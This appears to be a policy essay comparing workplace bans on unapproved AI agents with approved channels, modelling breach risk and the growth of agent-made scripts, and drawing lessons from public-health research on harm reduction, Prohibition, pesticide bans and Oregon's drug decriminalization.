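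Rare disasters cause a bigger problem. Suppose the firm with the weak ban also faces a possible $10 million breach, and each unapproved agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing one in a given year. This adds $500 to each agent's expected harm. With 200 users under the ban, the chance of a breach is about 1 percent each year, and total expected harm rises from $100,000 to $200,000.

If an approved agent is just as likely to cause a breach as an unapproved one, the channel's 440 users raise the chance of a breach to about 2.2 percent a year. Total expected harm under the channel is then $280,000, and the ban becomes the better policy. The two policies tie if the approved agent's limits cut the risk of a breach by 40 percent.

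The firm probably couldn't learn this from its own records. Under either policy, it would most likely go ten years without a breach and record only routine damage, which favours the channel. The strongest limits should therefore apply to actions that could cause a disaster, even if those limits do nothing about the small mistakes that fill the incident log.

The example also assumes that agents fail independently, but those on an approved channel share a list of permitted skills, a proxy server and often a supplier, so one malicious update could affect all 400 users on the same day. Unapproved agents vary more and are less likely to fail together, although many of them may run the same popular program. However, IT can shut down all the approved agents at once, which it cannot do with agents it has never found. A company that could not survive its worst loss should consider how likely that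 loss is and how large it could get, as well as the average loss.

### A maturity model for "bring your own AI"

*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) uses a different kind of model, which scores an employer's controls instead of its users. The model covers employees who use personal accounts for AI tools at work, and has five levels of "maturity", from prohibition to "optimized" governance. Bello and Hastings conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to where it would be with no controls.

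The calculation starts with seven families of technical control, including data-loss prevention, web filtering and identity management. *Coverage* is the number of families in use divided by seven. Coverage then determines the *gap*, the share of relevant risks that an employer's governance rules cannot in practice control:

Gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × coverage)

The starting gap of 0.77 depends on an assumption that only a quarter of what the main AI governance frameworks cover remains enforceable when the account belongs to the employee. A final score from 1 to 5 combines three quantities:

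Score = 1 + 4 × (0.40R + 0.30C + 0.30T)

R is the average reduction in three security outcomes: the risk of data theft, the time needed to detect it and the number of ways an attacker can get in. C is 1 minus the gap, and T is coverage.

| Level | Main features | Control families | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | Written ban only | 0 of 7 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 2. Awareness | Informal guidance, limited data scanning | 1 of 7 | 0.67 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
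| 3. Guardrails | Approved workflows, training | 3 of 7 | 0.47 | 2.6 to 3.1 |
| 4. Integrated | Named accountability, human checks | 6 of 7 | 0.18 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 5. Optimized | Continuous monitoring, automatic enforcement | 7 of 7 | 0.08 | 4.3 |

The gaps at levels 2 to 4 follow from the formula. The scores at those levels are the ranges Bello and Hastings got when they varied their assumptions.

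The finding against prohibition follows from the definitions. Level 1 is a ban with no technical controls, so its coverage is zero and its gap is the starting gap. Evidence about how employees respond to bans couldn't change this result, because the formula doesn't include their response. The formula also omits the number of users, so it can't represent the main purpose of a ban, which is to reduce that number.

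An enforced ban would get a very different score. An employer could forbid personal AI tools and back the ban with web filtering, a cloud access broker (which can block unapproved AI services), data-loss prevention and identity management. Those four of the seven families give a gap of about 0.37, which is better than level 3, where employees have an approved way to use AI. An approved channel with none of the seven families would have the same gap as the paper ban. The formula therefore compares employers by their security controls and can't show whether they should permit AI.

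Bello and Hastings acknowledge much of this. They write that coverage rises "by construction", call the model directional rather than empirical, and note that changing the weights cannot reverse the trend. But in their abstract they present the weakness of prohibition as a result of the model, and Canale and Soulis cite it to support their statement that prohibition alone does not solve the problem.

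Bello and Hastings also argue that a ban does nothing about employees' reasons for wanting the tools. This is plausible, but one of their main cases doesn't test it. Samsung's engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023 after the company had allowed its use, and Samsung banned it only afterwards, so the leak shows the danger of allowing a tool without controls.

### When agents create more software

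Both of these approaches describe a fixed situation. Canale and Soulis ask instead how the number of unapproved tools changes over time, given that agents leave behind scripts, automations and MCP servers. They call these *artifacts*. Their model starts with ordinary shadow IT, where employees add tools and the organization retires a share of them each month. The number of tools eventually levels off, because a larger stock means more retirements. With agents, the equation becomes

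X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

X is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t. A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and each creates ρ artifacts a month. A share δ of all artifacts goes out of use each month because IT finds and removes them or their owners abandon them. A share φ are "agentic", meaning that they can create artifacts without a person's involvement, and each of these creates σ new ones a month.

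If σφ is larger than δ, artifacts multiply faster than the organization retires them, and their number grows exponentially. If σφ is smaller, the number settles at ρ/(δ − σφ) artifacts per employee once everyone uses an agent.

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with invented values. Each agent user creates one artifact every two months, and the organization retires 5 percent of the stock a month. With their figures, σφ is 0.10, so the stock grows by at least 5 percent a month and doubles in 14 months or less. Raising the retirement rate to 15 percent stops the exponential growth, but the stock settles at 10 artifacts per employee, ten times the level in their example of ordinary shadow IT. To reach one per employee through retirement alone, the organization would have to retire 60 percent of the stock every month.

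Halving the number of agent users halves the number of artifacts below the threshold, from 10 per employee to five, but only slows their growth above it. Even if a ban persuaded every employee to stop using agents, 1,000 leftover artifacts growing by 5 percent a month would become about 1,800 within a year, and the employer would still have to find and remove them.

Canale and Soulis count approved alternatives among the ways to lower adoption. A ban that works would lower it too, but people may respond by hiding their artifacts, which lowers the retirement rate. If a ban halves adoption and cuts the retirement rate from 15 to 12 percent, the stock settles at 12.5 artifacts per employee, which is more than before the ban. If the retirement rate falls to 10 percent, the stock never settles.

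An approved channel also has a weakness, because approved agents create scripts too. The equation counts only artifacts from unapproved agents, so it would miss these scripts unless the employer tracked them separately. The employer can limit them by giving each script an owner and an expiry date, or by preventing agents from scheduling new tasks.

These calculations are hypothetical. Canale and Soulis do not claim that any organization is above the threshold, and they know of no measurement of σ. The evidence they cite shows that agents increasingly take actions, but not that their artifacts reproduce. If σ is close to zero, exponential growth is impossible and the model describes ordinary shadow IT with a faster supply of new tools. The equation also leaves out practical limits, such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating. Because X is a count of artifacts, a forgotten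 script that renames photos adds as much to it as one that can read the payroll. To estimate total harm, an employer would still have to multiply X by the average harm per artifact.

### Why employees conceal their use

The number of people who ignore a ban and the share of artifacts that IT can find both depend on whether employees admit what they are running. Waters-Lynch, Allen, Potts and Berg (2024) explain this behaviour in *Managing generative AI in firms* with a theory of "shadow user innovation". User innovation means improvements that people make to a product or process for their own use. In the shadow version, employees work out how to use AI in their jobs but don't tell their employer. Bello and Hastings cite the theory as one source for the claim that a ban without a usable alternative tends to turn open experiments into hidden ones. The employer then knows less about what employees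 are running and also loses useful ideas, because a method that one person keeps secret cannot spread to their colleagues.

Employees may hide their use of AI even when their employer doesn't object to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) mentions "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce far more and conceal the automation from their managers. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, explain this with agency theory, the branch of economics about people who delegate work to others whose effort they cannot fully observe. A manager who doesn't know that an analyst used ChatGPT may assume the work took many hours. The analyst keeps the time saved, while the firm bears the risk of errors and leaked client data. Employees may also take more risks with confidential information if nobody can tell that they used AI.

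By this reasoning, an employee will switch to an approved channel if the value of the approved agent, minus the personal drawbacks of being seen to use it, exceeds the value of their own agent minus the expected penalty. Those drawbacks might be extra work, less credit or a fear of losing the job. An employer can encourage switching by improving its agent or protecting people who use it openly. It can also make secret use riskier through detection and penalties, and research on Danish workers cited by Yang and colleagues suggests that employers' restrictions deter some people. But the people who continue under a ban are likely to be those who gain most from their agents or hide them best, so the average harm they cause may differ from what those who stopped were causing.

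Yang and colleagues tested part of this account at a large consulting firm. They hired two students with consulting experience to write research briefs for imaginary clients, first without AI and then with ChatGPT. The firm's managers evaluated the briefs, and a random half of the groups learned how the analysts had produced them. Disclosure gave managers better information but didn't significantly reduce the overall losses from the conflict between their interests and the analysts', because managers undervalued the analysts' contribution when ChatGPT was involved.

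An approved channel with logs makes this disclosure automatic. If managers use the logs to judge how hard people work, an employee could lose credit by switching to the safer agent and might sensibly keep using their own. An employer could reduce this risk by letting the security team see the logs but keeping them out of performance reviews.

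## Public-health studies of harm reduction

The break-even rule depends on how much safer a policy makes each use and how much use then rises. Public-health researchers have studied both effects in people who use drugs, mainly through programmes that provide sterile needles, substitute drugs such as methadone, supervised rooms for drug use, or naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. They have also studied whether people who come for a needle or a dose go on to see a nurse or start treatment. This contact is the counterpart of visibility, because health workers know little about drug users they never meet.

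Few of the studies are randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the programme. Some are natural experiments, which compare places that opened a programme with similar places that didn't. Cohort studies follow people over time, but people usually choose whether to take part, so those who do may differ from those who don't. Before-and-after comparisons of a single place are weaker still, because the drug supply may have changed at the same time.

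### Needle and syringe programmes

Needle programmes lower the risk of infection from each injection but do nothing about the strength of the drug.

In *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (2014), Aspinall and colleagues pooled 12 studies with at least 12,000 person-years of follow-up. People who used a needle and syringe programme had about a 34 percent lower risk of contracting HIV, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 57 percent reduction to a 1 percent increase. In the six higher-quality studies, the reduction was 58 percent and the interval excluded zero.

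The wider literature supports the same conclusion, but its quality is low. Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, examined 13 reviews that drew on 133 relevant studies, and rated only two of the reviews as having a low risk of bias. The reviews included just four randomized trials. Two of these compared ways of supplying needles, such as pharmacy sales with and without an exchange, and found no difference in risky injecting. These two trials couldn't show what happens to people who have no legal supply.

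In two cohort studies from the 1990s, in Montreal and Vancouver, people who used a needle programme contracted HIV more often than people who didn't. Later reviewers attributed this largely to who took part. Many participants injected cocaine, which people inject more often than heroin, and anyone could buy clean needles at a pharmacy, so the programmes may have attracted mainly those at highest risk. The programmes also limited how many needles a person could take. After both cities expanded their programmes, follow-up studies found either no increase in risk or a fall in HIV.

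The results for hepatitis C are less clear. *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi and colleagues, 2017) estimated that high use of needle programmes cut the risk of infection by 21 percent, but the data fitted anything from a 61 percent reduction to a 61 percent increase. In the European studies alone, the estimated reduction was 76 percent. According to LSHTM's *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, European researchers tended to measure whether people had a sterile syringe for every injection, while North American researchers often counted visits to the programme, although someone who visits every week can still run out of needles. None of these estimates comes from a randomized trial.

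Most programmes also offer advice, testing and referrals, but clients don't necessarily go on to treatment. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) reports that only 1 percent of clients at a rural programme in Portsmouth, Ohio, accepted a referral in 2018. The others may not have wanted treatment, or may have been unable to pay for it or find a place. Staff also can't see everywhere the needles go, because clients pass them on to friends. Two studies in the overview by Fernandes and colleagues suggest that these friends take more risks than people who collect needles themselves, but fewer than people who get no needles from a programme at all.

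### Opioid agonist treatment

Methadone and buprenorphine act on the same receptors as heroin and hold off withdrawal. Patients take a known dose, usually by mouth, so they have less need to inject street drugs of unknown strength. The treatment doesn't require them to give up opioids.

*Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 cohorts that had followed 122,885 people on methadone and 15,831 on buprenorphine. Among methadone patients, 11.3 per 1,000 died each year while in treatment, compared with 36.1 while out of it. The difference was proportionally larger for overdose deaths, with rates of 2.6 in treatment and 12.7 out of it. For buprenorphine patients, the overall death rates were 4.3 in treatment and 9.5 out of it.

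Patients who stay in treatment may be healthier or more settled than those who leave, which would exaggerate the benefit. Six of the cohort studies adjusted overall death rates for differences such as age, other illness or severity of drug use. The gap in death rates between patients in treatment and those who had left stayed the same in two studies and widened in four. The adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, but the results give no sign that treatment merely retains people who would have survived anyway.

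A larger review by Santo and colleagues, published in 2021, also included randomized trials. It covered 15 trials with 3,852 participants and 36 cohort studies with 749,634, according to the NHS's *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality and Specific Causes*. The review's main result, reported in the Carlat Report's *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality*, was that people in treatment died less than half as often as people outside it. More than 99 percent of the participants were in cohort studies, so the trials add little evidence on a rare outcome such as death. The benefit may also vary by place. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* reports that, in New South Wales between 2012 and 2018, there were 8.4 deaths per 1,000 person-years during treatment and 12.1 afterwards, a much smaller gap than Sordo and colleagues found.

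The risk of death is highest just after people start or stop treatment. Sordo and colleagues estimated that the death rate on methadone fell from 37.4 to 6.4 per 1,000 person-years over the first four weeks. New patients may get too high a first dose or still be taking street opioids. In the four weeks after people stopped, the rate was 32.1, compared with 13.5 after that. Potts, summarizing the review by Santo and colleagues, puts mortality in the four weeks after stopping at six times the rate during treatment. A programme that recruits many people but soon loses them could therefore save few lives.

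This treatment involves more contact than any other programme, because patients have to return to a clinician or pharmacist for their medicine. Staff can adjust the dose, may notice other illnesses, and find out when a patient stops coming, which is when that patient most needs help.

### Supervised consumption

At a supervised consumption site, people use drugs they bring themselves while trained staff stand by. The drugs are as strong as they would be elsewhere, but staff can respond if someone stops breathing. According to Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, Canada's federally approved sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths on the premises.

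The sites' effect on deaths in the surrounding area is harder to establish. The best-known evidence comes from Insite, which opened in Vancouver in 2003 as North America's first officially approved site. Marshall and colleagues (2011) compared overdose deaths before and after it opened. Deaths fell by 35 percent within 500 metres of the site, with no clear fall further away. The distant neighbourhoods are a rough control group, which makes this stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison. Even so, *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* rates the certainty of the evidence on such sites as low or very low.

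Garipy and colleagues looked for studies done after fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, had spread through the drug supply. They found six, all Canadian.

| Place | Comparison | Result for overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Areas with sites and matched areas without | No clear difference |
| Ontario | Areas with sites and a weighted mix of areas without | No difference overall; fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay |
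| Ontario | Before and after, no control group | Stable where sites opened, rising elsewhere |
| Four cities in Alberta | Before and after, no control group | About six fewer a month in Edmonton; no clear change in the other three |
| Alberta | Number of visits and number of deaths over time | Fewer deaths when visits were higher |
| Toronto | Before and after, by distance from a site | 67% lower within 500 metres; 24% lower beyond, which could be chance |

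The first two studies in the table have the strongest designs, and neither found a province-wide effect. In Toronto, a simple comparison of years can't separate the effects of the sites from those of other changes in the same neighbourhoods. Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2026) later added in a correction that the Toronto researchers had also run an analysis that adjusted for residents' circumstances and other health services. That analysis also found fewer deaths closer to the sites.

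The null results are weak evidence about how safe supervised use is, because the sites supervise only a small share of drug use. In Ontario, they cover less than 1 percent of the drug use that carries a risk of overdose. Even if supervision prevented every death on those occasions, deaths across the province would fall by only about 1 percent, which studies of this size could hardly detect. In Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, the neighbourhood around Insite, supervision covered about 5 percent of injections in the early 2000s. The British Columbia study also excluded that neighbourhood because no other area was similar enough for comparison.

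Outcomes other than deaths also matter. *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites* (Panagiotoglou, 2022), the British Columbia study in the table, found fewer reported overdoses, ambulance calls and emergency visits in areas that opened sites. The sites may have prevented overdoses, or staff may have dealt with them without calling an ambulance.

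Insite also connected people with other services. *Estimated Drug Overdose Deaths Averted by North America's First Medically-Supervised Safer Injection* describes earlier findings that, after the site opened, more people entered drug and alcohol treatment and syringe sharing fell. But supervision protects people only while they are being observed. *Innovations at the intersection of homelessness and substance use during the COVID-19* reports that a Toronto isolation centre for homeless people offered supervised drug use during the pandemic. Four people at the centre died of overdoses, all while using drugs unobserved.

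### Take-home naloxone

Naloxone blocks the effect of opioids and restores breathing. It gives no high, so people have no reason to misuse it. Someone who has lost consciousness can't administer it to themselves, so programmes train drug users and the people around them to recognize an overdose and give it. Between 1996 and 2010, US programmes trained more than 50,000 people, who reversed more than 10,000 overdoses, according to *Overdose rescues by trained and untrained participants and change in opioid use*.

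Some of those people would have survived without naloxone, so not every reversal saved a life. Walley and colleagues (2013) made a better estimate from 19 communities in Massachusetts that had started training at different times and on different scales. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* reports their finding that, after adjustment for differences in population and drug use, opioid death rates were 27 percent lower in communities that had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents than in communities with no programme, and 46 percent lower in those that had trained more. We'd expect a larger effect where more people were trained if naloxone was responsible, but those places may also have been doing more about overdoses in other ways.

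The same review includes an example of a weaker design. In the county that includes Chicago, yearly overdose deaths rose 2.4-fold in the four years before a naloxone programme began and fell by 30 percent in the three years after it. Without a comparison county, we can't tell how much of the fall would have happened without the programme.

A later study, *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, covered all 351 municipalities in Massachusetts. It examined standing orders, which let pharmacists supply naloxone to anyone without an individual prescription. Opioid death rates fell over time in municipalities where pharmacies adopted standing orders, relative to those where pharmacies did not.

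Naloxone involves the least contact of the four programmes, because a person can collect a kit after a short training session and never come back. The experts consulted for *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* thought that laws widening access would not directly affect how many people are addicted to opioids unless the laws were combined with links to treatment or prevention.

### Did people use more drugs when it became safer?

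Opponents of these programmes expect risk compensation, which economists usually call moral hazard. If naloxone makes an overdose less likely to kill, more people may take opioids, or take larger doses. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee tested this in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), using differences in when US states passed laws to widen access to naloxone. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts after the laws took effect, and no overall fall in opioid deaths. If they are right, deaths from extra opioid use offset the lives that naloxone saved.

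Packham's study of needle programmes compared 79 US counties where 86 programmes opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. In her main estimate, HIV diagnoses fell by 15 percent, or about one per 100,000 residents a year, while opioid deaths rose by 22 percent, or about two per 100,000. On these figures, there were roughly two more deaths for every HIV diagnosis the programmes prevented.

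Packham suggests that deaths rose because free equipment makes injecting cheaper, clients may meet other users and new suppliers, and a town that opens a programme may seem more tolerant of drugs. Arrests for possessing opioids rose by 13 to 28 percent after programmes opened, which fits an increase in use. The rise in deaths appeared in all 105 versions of her analysis and was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 76 of them.

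However, she had no direct measure of drug use. Most of the effect came from programmes that opened from 2013 onward, as fentanyl was spreading, and it was largest in rural counties. Death rates in the two groups of counties had moved in parallel before the openings, and she got similar results when she compared counties with their neighbours. These checks make it less likely that the programmes opened where deaths were already climbing, but they can't rule out that fentanyl reached a county at about the same time as its needle programme. In *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*, McKenna criticizes the study for neglecting local conditions of this kind.

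A simulation published in June 2026 produced a result opposite to Packham's observations. Researchers at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, modelled funding cuts to needle programmes and projected up to 6.9 percent more overdose deaths over five years. This result depends on the benefits they built into the model, so it isn't evidence against Packham's observations. Real cuts may provide such evidence. Psychiatric News' *Federal funding cuts to syringe service programs may result in 56000 deaths* reports that a presidential order of July 2025 halted funding for harm-reduction services.

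Research on naloxone laws is also divided. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found more deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine after states passed such laws, but *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose* cites analyses in which overdose deaths fell by 9 to 14 percent. Part of the disagreement may come from studying laws instead of naloxone. A law can let pharmacists supply naloxone even if few drug users collect it, whereas Walley and colleagues counted the people who had received training. States may also have passed these laws because deaths were rising.

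Emergency visits are a poor measure of risk compensation for another reason, which Packham raises about her own hospital data. Someone who survives an overdose because a friend had naloxone may go to hospital, whereas without it they would have died at home. More visits could therefore mean more drug use, fewer deaths per overdose, or both.

Studies of individuals mostly find no increase in drug use. Five of the cohort studies of needle programmes covered by Fernandes and colleagues measured how often people injected. One found a decrease and four found no difference. In pooled British data on 2,143 people, those who combined substitution treatment with a full supply of clean needles injected about 21 fewer times a month than others, though the treatment probably explains much of the difference. These studies rely on drug users' own reports, and they would miss anyone who started using drugs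 because a programme had opened.

*Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* finds no clear evidence of risk compensation among heroin users with access to naloxone. It offers the explanation that naloxone brings on sudden withdrawal, which users dread. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, ten drug users said they were more careful when naloxone was around because they didn't want anyone to have to use it on them. The sample is too small to prove much, but these accounts suggest why naloxone may encourage risk less than a more comfortable safety measure would. *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths* criticizes research on moral hazard for not explaining the circumstances in which extra drug use would occur.

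The evidence does not show a general rise in drug use after these programmes, but it is too weak to exclude one in some places. The Massachusetts results suggest that any extra use there was too small to outweigh the protection from naloxone. The concern about increased drug use is more serious for needle programmes in a county where fentanyl is widespread, because sterile needles prevent infections but not overdoses. A modest increase in injecting could cause more deaths than the needles prevent. The net effect therefore depends on whether the safety measure addresses the main cause of harm.

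### What the successful programmes shared

The programmes with the best results gave people a safer way to do something they were already doing, such as by replacing heroin with methadone or used needles with sterile ones. A substitute works only if it suits the way people take drugs. Smoking has overtaken injecting as the main way of using drugs in Canada, but few supervised consumption sites there allow smoking, so most have little to offer many of the people at risk.

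Easy access also seems to matter. Needle programmes did better when people could get a clean needle for every injection, and results in Montreal and Vancouver improved after the cities relaxed their limits. In Alberta, deaths fell most clearly around Edmonton's site, which is central and close to public transport, while the result for Calgary's less central site was uncertain. The panel on naloxone laws expected substantial benefits only where anyone could get the medicine cheaply and without a prescription. It added that cost and stigma keep people away from pharmacies, and that community programmes are more likely to reach those at greatest risk.

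People also need to be able to come forward without punishment. Canadian supervised sites operate under a federal exemption from drug law, which protects clients on the premises without decriminalizing drugs elsewhere. Garipy and colleagues list police presence and stigma among the reasons people stay away, and fear of arrest discourages bystanders from using naloxone. People who think using a service will get them into trouble may avoid it even if it is free and close by.

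No study measured how much each of these features contributes on its own, and the strongest results come from combining services. In one cohort that Fernandes and colleagues describe, people who took methadone and got all their needles from a programme contracted HIV about a third as often as people who used neither service or made only partial use of them. For hepatitis C, the rates were 3.5 infections per 100 person-years with full use of both services and 23.2 with no harm reduction. People who made full use of both may already have been more careful, so the combination probably accounts for only part of the difference.

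## Public-health studies of bans, and what carries over to a workplace

Most studies of needle programmes and methadone compare people who used a service with people who didn't, in places where street drugs were illegal for both groups. They measure the effect of adding harm reduction to a ban, but not the effect of the ban itself. The best evidence on that comes from places where governments introduced or lifted a ban.

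### Alcohol prohibition in the United States

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution prohibited the production, sale and transport of alcohol. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) notes that the federal ban did not cover drinking or possession, but some local laws restricted those.

Nobody recorded how much people drank illegally during Prohibition, so economists infer it from the effects of drinking. In 1991, Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated it from deaths, admissions to mental hospitals and arrests. They concluded that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent.

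Another common measure is deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that usually results from long-term drinking. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2003), Dills and Miron report an average of 7.3 deaths per 100,000 people a year during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997. But the rate began to decline in 1908 and had nearly reached its low point by 1919, before the national ban took effect. After comparing states and allowing for other influences, they estimate that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. Earlier writers had credited it with cutting the rate by almost half.

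Other estimates differ widely. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and "possibly even" increased it. He suggested that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that bootleggers could supply it without raising prices much. Jacks and colleagues cite estimates that prices rose at least fivefold. They add that apparent consumption in 1934, the first year after repeal, was 37 percent of its 1910 peak, though the Great Depression probably explains part of the drop.

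Economists also disagree about the state bans that preceded the national one. Dills and Miron found that the state bans hardly affected cirrhosis. *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) accounted for when each state began enforcing its law and which counties were already dry, and found that the laws significantly reduced deaths. The county data may not be reliable enough for this, because Jacks and colleagues found about three-quarters of the entries wrong in the few states they checked. Still, most of the estimates suggest that people drank less, so widespread evasion doesn't mean that a ban has failed to reduce use.

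The average drink became more dangerous during Prohibition. Mark Thornton, writing in 1991 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains this with the "Iron Law of Prohibition", which holds that harsher enforcement leads to stronger products. A bootlegger's largest cost is avoiding detection, and a crate of whiskey holds more alcohol than a crate of beer. The price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of spirits by 270 percent, so drinkers moved to spirits.

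Bootleggers also redistilled industrial alcohol. In the mid-1920s, the federal government ordered manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove by redistilling, and some people drank the poisoned alcohol. Older estimates of the resulting deaths range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. To get a better figure, Jacks and colleagues compared cities that legalized alcohol at different times after 1933. Legalization was associated with an 11.6 percent fall in deaths from accidents other than car accidents, a category that includes poisoning, or 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year. Legal alcohol probably made drunken accidents more common, so the fall in poisonings may have been even larger.

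For infants, repeal had the opposite effect. In *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, the same three economists found that infant deaths rose by 4.0 percent in counties that legalized alcohol and by 4.7 percent in dry counties next to them. They attribute about 27,000 infant deaths between 1933 and 1939 to repeal and conclude that it probably harmed public health overall in that period. If they are right, Prohibition may have been preventing more deaths than it caused by the time it ended, at least leaving murders aside, and many of the people it protected were not drinkers.

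### Abstinence-only education

A ban that exists only on paper has more in common with abstinence-only education, which teaches young people to avoid sex and doesn't promote condoms. Both tell people not to do something without making it harder to do. Researchers can also test abstinence-only programmes in trials, which they can't easily do with a national law.

KFF Health News' *Abstinence-Only Sex Education Programs Not Effective at Preventing Spread of HIV* describes a review of 13 US trials with about 15,940 young people, most of them in school programmes. The programmes did not lead more participants to abstain, whether or not they had already had sex, according to aidsmap's *Abstinence only education doesn't work in developed countries*. In another version of the review, *Abstinence-only programs for HIV infection prevention in high-income countries* (2007), Underhill, Operario and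 Montgomery concluded that the programmes neither lowered nor raised the risk of HIV. They caution that the trials relied on self-reports, that the analyses often ignored people who dropped out, and that the results may apply only to young Americans.

The trials don't support the claim that telling people to stop is enough, or that it provokes them to do more. They can't show whether it makes people more secretive, since a participant who had learned to hide their behaviour would also have hidden it from the researchers. Unlike these programmes for students, an employer can start enforcing its rule on staff at any time.

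### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

The strongest case for prohibition comes from Sri Lanka. In 1995, its suicide rate was 47 per 100,000, one of the highest in the world, and most suicides were by pesticide poisoning. Small farmers kept the chemicals at home, and most people who poisoned themselves acted on impulse. The government restricted the import and sale of the most toxic products in 1995 and 1998, and by 2005 the suicide rate had halved. The University of Bristol, summarizing research by David Gunnell and colleagues, reports 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. Other changes, such as better medical care, may have helped, but *Policymaking 'under the radar'* reports that the decline was more closely linked to regulation than to employment, divorce, civil conflict or overall pesticide use.

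In a second round of bans between 2008 and 2011, the government phased out three pesticides that accounted for three-quarters of fatal pesticide poisonings, cutting import quotas by a third each year. Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) found in *Suicide prevention through means restriction* that the pesticide suicide rate halved between 2011 and 2015, while the overall suicide rate fell by 21 percent. Rice yields rose over the study period, so farmers apparently managed without the banned products.

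Some people turned to other methods. According to the paper's main table, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides in 2015 than expected from the earlier trend, and 394 more suicides by other means. The paper's text puts the second figure at 645, but 394 fits better with the separate estimate of 495 fewer suicides overall. The switch to other methods therefore seems to have offset less than half of the drop in pesticide suicides.

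*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) used records of 79,780 patients at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. After the second round of bans, the share of patients who had taken pesticides fell from 45.5 to 27.5 percent, and the share who had taken medicines doubled. Many people still poisoned themselves, but with substances less likely to kill them, and deaths across all substances fell from 6.5 to 1.7 percent of patients.

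Further bans on four much less toxic pesticides took effect in 2015, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Pesticide poisonings did not become less common, and the share of pesticide patients who died was about twice what the trend before these bans predicted. People may have replaced the milder products with more dangerous ones. Fewer hospitals took part after 2016, but the result was similar when Noghrehchi and colleagues left out the later years.

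Other countries have had similar success with pesticide restrictions. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review of 23 studies from 15 countries, found that pesticide suicides fell in 19 of the studies. In six places with comparable figures, suicides by other methods fell or stayed the same. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that Sri Lanka's suicide rate has fallen by 70 percent since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly because of regulation.

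Sri Lanka banned the most lethal pesticides and left farmers with the rest, which reduced the average harm of a poisoning more than the number of poisonings. An employer would do something similar by banning agents that can delete records or move money and allowing agents that only sort and draft. If it banned a harmless scheduling agent while a more powerful one remained easy to get, it could repeat the result of the 2015 bans.

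### Decriminalization in Oregon and British Columbia

In November 2020, Oregon voters passed Measure 110, which made the state the first in the US to decriminalize possession of all illegal drugs for personal use. The measure took effect in February 2021 and moved millions of dollars into treatment, housing and harm reduction. Fatal overdoses in the state rose by about 50 percent in 2021.

Two early studies disagreed about whether the measure was responsible. Spencer attributed 182 extra deaths in 2021 to it, while Joshi and colleagues found no effect. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, argue that neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, which spread rapidly through Oregon's drug supply in the first half of 2021, just as the measure took effect.

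They tracked fentanyl by its share of the drugs that police sent to laboratories, and used trends in other states to estimate Oregon's death rate without the measure. Before accounting for fentanyl, they estimated that Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than expected. The estimate changed to 0.51 fewer deaths once they included fentanyl, a difference from the expected rate that could be due to chance. Adding fentanyl to Spencer's model also made the estimated effect statistically insignificant.

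This doesn't prove that decriminalization was harmless, because the data are consistent with anything from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years. Decriminalization may also have distorted the measure of fentanyl by changing which drugs the police seized. By March 2024, treatment services had not expanded enough to meet demand, and police complained that they could no longer deal with drug use in public. Oregon's legislature voted that month to restore criminal penalties, six months before Zoorob and colleagues published their results.

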